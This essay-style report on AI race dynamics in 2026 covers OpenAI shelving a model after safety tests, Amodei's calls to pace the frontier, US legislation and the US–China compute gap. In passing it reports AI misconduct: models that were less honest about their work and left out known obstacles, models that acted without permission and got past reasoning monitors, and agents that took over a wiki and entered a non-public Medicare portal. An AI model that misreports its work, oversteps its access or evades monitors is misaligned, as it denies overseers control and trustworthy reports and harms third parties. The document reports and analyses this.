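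On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

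Beaumont reported that OpenAI had delayed the model, while IANS reported in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) that the company had cancelled it. Cancellation now seems more likely, because OpenAI does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

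The grounds for releasing the successor are less clear than those for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's safety document in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, which resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may well have been much smaller in the new model, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release. Jain had said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November.

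OpenAI seems to have compared each new model mainly with the one already on the market. That standard is natural for a company whose customers want steady improvement, but it is weak when capabilities are rising, because a model that misbehaves as often as its predecessor can do more damage if it is better at hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for speeding up AI research. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at getting past monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI had made central to its defences in August. Mowshowitz thinks such monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they also watch what the model does, but doubts that this will last.

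Even so, a safety finding stopped a planned release. Nothing similar happened at Trinity or in the collider reviews. OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales from a better product in a close commercial race, but kept its place in that race because it could continue developing the next model and said it expected future ones to be even more capable.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents with the same inclinations and greater skill could take over the internet and do hundreds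 of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it, which was more than Anthropic had done in August.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause campaigners asked for in 2023. He saw no use for the extra time, because the models then were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach the critical level could greatly reduce the risk.

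This argument is stronger than it may look, because the value of a delay depends on what people can learn during it, which few safety reviews cover. But if researchers can learn to control dangerous models only by studying nearly dangerous ones, the useful time for a pause comes late, when companies have the most money at stake and rivals are closest to winning.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.
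2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away, whatever its rivals did. Evaluators can make a promise to slow down believable, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. Anthropic could not carry out the other two steps alone. Amodei thought some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

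Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the call for a slower pace. Beaumont reported Altman's warning that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems. Endorsements like these commit leaders to little, as Musk's signature on the 2023 letter had shown, but they are still useful. If each leader would slow down provided that the others did, they need to know this about one another before any of them can act on it, and public statements are a first step towards that.

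### Three objections

David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. His challenge has some force, because no company needs a law to test its models for longer or to start its next one later. Anthropic had also abandoned its promise to pause alone only seven months before Amodei's essay, so it was reasonable to ask why it now wanted the government to impose a restraint that it would not impose on itself. But Sacks's challenge does not address the problem that the employees had described in July, which is that a company can believe everybody should slow down and still expect to achieve little by slowing down alone.

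Other critics suspected self-interest. Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic's June report appeared days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars. A company near the front can gain from a general slowdown because challengers lose the chance to overtake it. Rules can also burden small competitors more than large ones. Amodei acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

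The motive cannot be ruled out, but it fits some of the facts poorly. Companies preparing to sell shares do not usually warn that their product might take over the internet, and delaying the next model's training also delays the revenue from it. A proposal can also be right even if it benefits the person who makes it. A more useful question is whether the rules would bind the leader as tightly as everyone else. Giving outside evaluators access to Anthropic's own training would do so, but an agreed speed limit might not, depending on how it treated companies that were behind.

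The third worry was that a slower America would help China. Amodei shares this worry up to a point, since he has always argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed slowing down at home while restricting China's progress, mainly through chip controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backed three bills for this purpose and thought the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. His whole plan depends on whether he is right about the size of that advantage.

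### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The government responded quickly. On 29 September, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

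Deadlines came two months later, on 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they know what minimum to check against. The deadlines are commendably short, but they concern who examines a company's controls, and a company could meet both while training its next model as fast as before.

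Only a law could bind a company that preferred not to take part. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, and none had passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up tests of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ mostly in how much they would demand:

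| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions of their models that harm third parties, and allows the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

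The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have started in mid-2028. In September Amodei had predicted an internet takeover in 6 to 12 months. His forecast may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, the companies will have to rely on voluntary restraint during the period he fears most.

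None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei also argued that a federal law should be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a company should not escape liability for harm merely because it obeyed the safety rules. A company that wanted a weak national law to protect it from strict state ones would probably not take either position.

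### What Anthropic did without waiting

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. He also announced several things Anthropic was already doing or would start to do.

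Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

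The speed limit, a new idea, would make a company wait after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed it to draw a line between two ways of using AI to improve AI. Companies have for years used AI for tasks such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human involved or able to follow. Amodei thinks this "full" recursive self-improvement may become possible soon and that no company should do it. He suggested that a law set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first and let a regulator lengthen it considerably.

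As an experiment, Anthropic would initially wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time.

A wait like this slows progress by less than its length suggests. The company can keep using its previous model for research, so it loses only the extra help the better model would have given. Its staff can also prepare experiments to run on the fifteenth day. The commitment covers only capability research, so they could use the new model for safety work immediately, which is arguably the commitment's best feature. Anthropic itself decides whether a model advances the frontier, although its embedded evaluators may be able to tell whether the company follows the rule.

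### Whether two weeks is worth anything

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. The second essay's figure of 14 days per model generation left him close to speechless, and he decided that 85 would have been a fairer number than 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He calculated that if six more generations remain before humans can no longer stop the process, and nothing else advances while each one waits, Anthropic's promise would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

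By the same calculation, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days for each of six generations would add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. That reaches the lower end of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said in September could make a great difference. So on Häggström's assumptions, the law would provide about the delay Amodei wanted, and the voluntary version would provide less than a quarter as much. Both figures are too high, because work would surely continue during the waits. The voluntary version also applies to only one company, so a rival that did not wait could reach the same point on the original date.

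Häggström does not accept that last consideration as an excuse. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whether or not others do the same. He supports a position known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which bloggers and AI commentators debated that autumn. The earlier example of a careful company and a careless rival gives his view some support, because the total risk falls if the careful company stops, unless stopping makes the rival more dangerous.

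Amodei thinks it would. He also rejects the idea that each company carries a fixed probability of disaster. In his second essay he argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The two men disagree more about the danger than about the morality of racing. A two-week wait, or even a 90-day one, is absurd if the current path probably ends in disaster, but two weeks of extra checking at each step is a modest, sensible addition if careful companies can get the risk very low. Neither man can show the other how likely disaster is, and Amodei does not name a finding that would convince him to stop. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell how much his condition differs from a general assurance that Anthropic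 means well.

### The charge that Anthropic is racing too

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than a thousand signatures.

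Some of the signatories were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The two groups presumably agree on very little about what Anthropic should do instead, but they can still notice the same inconsistency.

Amodei's essay of 30 November defends the "race to the top", the strategy that the statement attacked, with an example from hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes the main objection, which is that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' practices when it is in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

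Mowshowitz thinks this leaves Anthropic running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its competitors into both. If the industry's best practices are still far from good enough, the first race does not make up for the second. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying in front. This seems the most serious difficulty for Anthropic. Its example about job candidates is believable and shows that competitors imitate things that help them recruit, but it gives no reason to think they would imitate a six-week delay.

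### Delays under compulsion and delays by choice

It is tempting to count every pause in these months as a victory over race pressure. They had quite different causes.

| Measure | Length | What led to it | Needs others to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra was at the Critical level | No |
| OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluation | 11 days | A model's access to the internet | No |
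| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Seven weeks until its successor | Poor results in internal tests | No |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | At least six weeks | Precaution | No |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps to improve the next | 14 days per model | Precaution | No |
| The same wait as a legal requirement | 60 to 90 days per model | Precaution | Yes, Congress |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | Not fixed | Precaution | Yes, rivals and governments |

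OpenAI's two training pauses are weak evidence that a company in a race will hold back for the sake of others. Its models had got out of its control, so it had selfish reasons to stop and fix them. CERN also stopped to make repairs after the LHC's accident in 2008. Gao was too pessimistic in July, since OpenAI did stop on its own, but OpenAI's assessment had been inadequate because it left some runs unmonitored until one went wrong. Competition may have caused that neglect, but nobody outside the company can say, and oversight failures also happen at organizations without rivals.

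OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example, because the company acted on a test result before the public had the model. The decision came from experience as well as foresight, since OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that exceeded their instructions and was now looking for that fault.

Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest example of restraint. According to Amodei, no accident forced the delay, no rival had agreed to match it, and it held up development, whereas Anthropic's earlier precautions had mostly affected sales. His account is the main evidence so far, and a company can start a training run late for ordinary reasons. If the embedded evaluators confirm his account, the delay will be the clearest example in the three cases of people in a race giving up time before anything had gone wrong.

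The 14-day wait allows a rough measurement of race pressure, which the histories of the bomb and the collider do not. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be suitable if the law held every American company to it, but Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14. The difference of 46 to 76 days per model is approximately how much the company shortens its wait because others might not wait. Some of the difference may have other causes, since Anthropic describes its version as a first experiment and may extend it. But the company has published both numbers, so it is knowingly being less careful than it thinks it ought to be.

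## 2026: how close China is, and whether a lead can be spent on safety

How long American companies can wait without losing their lead depends partly on how far behind China is, and estimates range from two to nine months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from 12 to 14. A Mozilla report puts China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, thinks the American laboratories are six to nine months ahead.

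Timing probably explains some of this disagreement. Chinese developers had kept close with the help of smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres abroad, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In November the US government and the American companies acted against all three, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described the lead as growing to nine months, up from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, treats nine months as an upper limit on how far the lead may grow, so that figure is partly a forecast.

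The gap looks much smaller in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October the figure was about 3 percent (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But in July a British and American study of hacking ability gave Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, a score of 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

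These results are consistent, because a weaker model can score almost as well as the best models on a broad test they have nearly mastered and still fail at the hardest tasks. The hacking test is more relevant here because hacking by AI agents led OpenAI to pause. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies hold back, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, so they may understate the American lead.

### Computing power, chips and downloads

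The American lead in computing power is much larger, and the estimates of it are closer together. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of total capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, or a little over six to one. Wang's figure is about seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives ten to one.

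Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to work out how much power its computers could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it contained. They estimated that Horinger had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3 and 12 percent given the uncertainty about Horinger alone.

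A single site is weak evidence of a country's total computing power, and satellite images of China miss the chips that its companies rent abroad. These rented chips equal about a million H100s in 2026, or twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site, and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the South China Morning Post. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. This gap looks even wider than the one in national capacity, partly because Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips as well as Huawei's.

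China is ahead in two respects. First, it has more room to expand its electricity supply, which Yew and Wen think could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Extra power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Second, its open-weight models are widely downloaded. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites a spring report in which they accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models did. Downloads reflect price and openness as well as ability, and the best American models aren't available to download.

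### Forethought's case that the US can afford to slow down

Amodei thought the American lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026) argues this in more detail in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing and asks only how much it would weaken the United States in its rivalry with China. Under pacing, companies would limit the computing power they spend on research but keep deploying the AI they have. Parrack concludes that the effect on the rivalry would be acceptable, because the advantage that matters is a lead of several years in computing power, not a lead of a few months in research.

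Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That would not make its research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates it would be 1.9 times as fast if both companies had equally capable AI. This is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87), so a reasonable rule of thumb is that research speed grows with the square root of computing power.

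With this rule one can work out how much speed a company gives up by diverting its computers to other work. Suppose the Chinese company continues at full speed and copies nothing, and measure the lead in months of Chinese research:

| American research speed (Chinese speed = 1) | Share of its research computing power the American company uses | Change in its lead per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | All of it | Grows by 11 months |
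| 1.4 | 57% | Grows by 5 months |
| 1 | 29% | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | 7% | Shrinks by 6 months |
| 0 | None | Shrinks by 12 months |

An American company could therefore keep pace with less than a third of its research computers and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack also suggests that it could instead do twice as much research as its Chinese rival and still pull further ahead.

Without this advantage, a company with a lead of six to nine months could stop its research completely for only that long before losing the lead. The legally required waits that Amodei proposed could together last longer. If research stopped completely during them and China did not wait, the American companies would have to make up the difference by working faster between waits.

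Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit of this kind. Companies could devote no more than 15 percent of their computing power to capabilities research, and would publish how they use it for independent auditors to check. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI improving AI by about a year. In their example, an American company devotes 64 percent of its computing power to such research before the limit. If a Chinese rival with 3.5 times less computing power also devoted 64 percent, the American company would need 18 percent to keep pace. At 15 percent, it would be about 90 percent as fast and lose a little over a month of its lead each year. That is a small loss for a year's delay, if the rule of thumb holds. However, they think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments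 to use it to prepare something more durable.

Parrack also argues that a country benefits from running AI as well as from improving it. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If each used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. This assumes that the United States uses no more computing power for research in total than China does. If four American companies each used half a unit, the ratio would fall to 14 to one, which would hardly change the conclusion.

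Pacing might not even slow a company down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Its agents had turned a German software wiki into a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. A company working at a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But OpenAI stayed near the front despite its pauses, which suggests that rushing was still faster overall, at least for a company that didn't bear all the consequences of its mistakes.

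### What could make the lead disappear

If American companies could do research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have been growing by almost a year every year, but most measures show it shrinking until the autumn of 2026. One explanation is that computing power didn't yet matter so much. Parrack expects it to speed up research increasingly as AI does more of the work, which makes the 1.9 figure more a forecast than a description of the past few years. The other explanation is that catching up is easier than staying ahead, particularly for those who can copy.

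Parrack accepts the danger of copying and calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing weights, learning research secrets or distilling models. The American companies were not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state, and slowing down would give them time to do so. That is a good reason to slow down, but until the security work is finished, nobody can safely count on the lead that is supposed to provide that time.

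Distillation differs from theft because a rival can distil a model only once it has access to it, so distillation depends on somebody else having made the advance. *America First*, a blog post, points out that if Chinese companies mainly follow American ones in this way, calling this a capabilities race is misleading. Slower American progress would then slow China too. This effect can't last indefinitely, because Chinese companies clearly have capable researchers and may start making their own discoveries once they catch up.

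Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. This possibility is serious because the nine-to-one ratio compares countries, while the 3.5-to-one ratio compares companies. If the leading Chinese company has less than about 29 percent of China's computing power, a national project combining all of it would have more than the American company in Parrack's comparison. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, not how many it has nationally.

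Pooling chips would still be hard. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. By Epoch AI's conversion, together they would provide about 60 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 alone. Older Huawei chips and foreign ones would add to that, but they are scattered among many owners, and the United States could restrict the use of those located abroad.

The case for pacing therefore depends on export controls, whose effectiveness is disputed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail, because of smuggling and because AI progress depends less on hardware than it used to. The November measures seem to have hurt Chinese companies more than this prediction would suggest, though it is too early to know whether the measures will last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) expects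 Washington to settle between strict enforcement and trading the controls away in a deal with China.

Losing the lead by accident may be the hardest danger to guard against. A government that thought it was nine months ahead might be only two months ahead, and it would learn this from a Chinese release after it had already slowed down. Slowing in small steps, with a way to speed up again, would limit the damage.

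### The case that slowing would hand China the lead

President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei first called for one. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to a TechRadar article also called *Pacing the Frontier*.

Anthropic had made a version of this argument in May. It described two scenarios for 2028. In one, America has tightened its export controls and stopped distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it has not, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic thought cooperation with China on safety was more likely in the first, so it saw a large lead as a way to make an agreement possible. In the 2013 race model, too, a leader who is further ahead can be more careful.

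Trump is right about a complete halt by one side, which would use up any plausible lead in months. His argument is much weaker against a partial slowdown that leaves American research as fast as Chinese research. It also assumes that the race has a finish line. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that it doesn't, because rivals can reproduce whatever the leader achieves. The American nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted only four years. But recursive self-improvement might turn a lead of a few months into a much bigger one before rivals could copy the leader. The people who most fear recursive self-improvement therefore have the strongest reasons both to slow down and to worry about being second.

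A closer race may make a deal more attractive. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues that a country far ahead thinks mostly about what it would gain by winning, while two countries at rough parity must both take seriously the possibility of losing. If they fear being dominated more than they want to dominate, they should be more willing to stop. In the 2013 model, a close rival makes the leader less careful, but teams in that model can't make binding agreements. Parity could therefore make an agreement more valuable while also increasing the danger until one is reached.

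### What China is racing for

The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. He called on all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. In the remarks Global Times printed, he neither offered nor refused to slow down.

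Global Times was more hostile. The analysts it interviewed saw the proposal as a way for the leading American companies to turn a temporary advantage into permanent rules. They pointed out that Anthropic was asking others to slow down while buying enormous amounts of computing power, including through a 45-billion-dollar agreement with the data-centre company Nscale. A state-run newspaper has its own reasons to say this, but Sacks and other American critics had made much the same accusation. Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls on China in the same essay, so Chinese readers understandably took his plan as an attempt to keep them behind.

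In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never agree to a pace that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI to get a deal that binds both countries. Salib would therefore bargain with the American lead, whereas Parrack wants to preserve it. These aims eventually conflict, because the United States can't bargain with a lead it refuses to give up.

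The Chinese government may not be pursuing the same goal as the American companies. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach artificial general intelligence. They want to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing, health care and education, although the military and security services want it as well. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese companies that focus on making models cheap and efficient, partly because they have less money and fewer good chips.

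China's proposed export controls fit this picture fairly well. In October its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers running restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. A government secretly rushing to build superintelligence would probably not leave its companies so free to publish their best work. But the list shows that Beijing wants to keep some AI technology from rivals.

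Policymakers' aims don't determine what their companies will build, however. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a global ranking in agentic coding, in which AI writes software with little supervision. AI needs the same skill to help build its successors, so a country could come close to recursive self-improvement by making better programming tools, even if it never set out to.

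### Belfield's warning about races that did not exist

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, warned that well-meaning people might push for a crash programme in AI because they wrongly believed that a dangerous rival was about to win. He thought people had made this mistake twice before. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb believed they were racing Germany, which gave up on an industrial bomb programme in 1942, as the Alsos mission later confirmed. In the late 1950s, American planners feared a "missile gap". Their intelligence services expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest, far more than it actually had.

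Belfield estimates that the first mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the second brought large missile forces forward by about five years. The missile estimate is better founded, because the Soviet Union did begin a build-up about five years later. The bomb estimate is closer to a guess, since it depends on what governments would have paid for in peacetime. Belfield grants that the bomb scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew. He advises being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before starting a sprint, and distrusting demands for secrecy. He also advises experts not to give up their influence too easily.

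The parallel with Trinity is weakest on whether a rival exists. The Allies needed captured papers to learn how far the Germans had got, but anybody can download a Chinese model and test it, and American companies already use such models in their products. Even the lowest estimates of Chinese ability put China months behind, whereas the German bomb effort had stopped years before the Trinity test.

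The comparison with the missile gap is stronger on what the rival intends. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles by 1961 but chose not to, and the Americans had wrongly assumed it was building as many as it could. Belfield suggests looking for signs of a sprint, such as top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, a concentration of computing power or a surge in government spending. Judging by the first two, China does not appear to be sprinting. Its companies publish their models, and its largest known computing sites are small by American standards. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because intelligence can also underestimate a rival. American officials once expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it needed only four years.

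Companies can also profit from the belief in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a contest with China, in a period when the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. A warning can be true even if some people profit from it, but their profit is a reason to ask for evidence of China's plans as well as its products.

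Mistakes of this sort can happen on either side. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the United States was secretly breaking the treaty that banned such weapons. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. If the United States slowed its AI research and China could not verify this, Chinese officials might assume that the work was continuing in secret and speed up their own. The outside evaluators and audited reports on computing power that Americans have proposed for their own companies could therefore also help show China that a slowdown was real, if China had some reason to trust them.

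Belfield was mainly concerned with races between countries, but the closest rivals of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are one another. Good evidence that China was not sprinting would remove a major argument against a law that slowed all American companies equally. It would matter much less to a company deciding whether to slow down alone.
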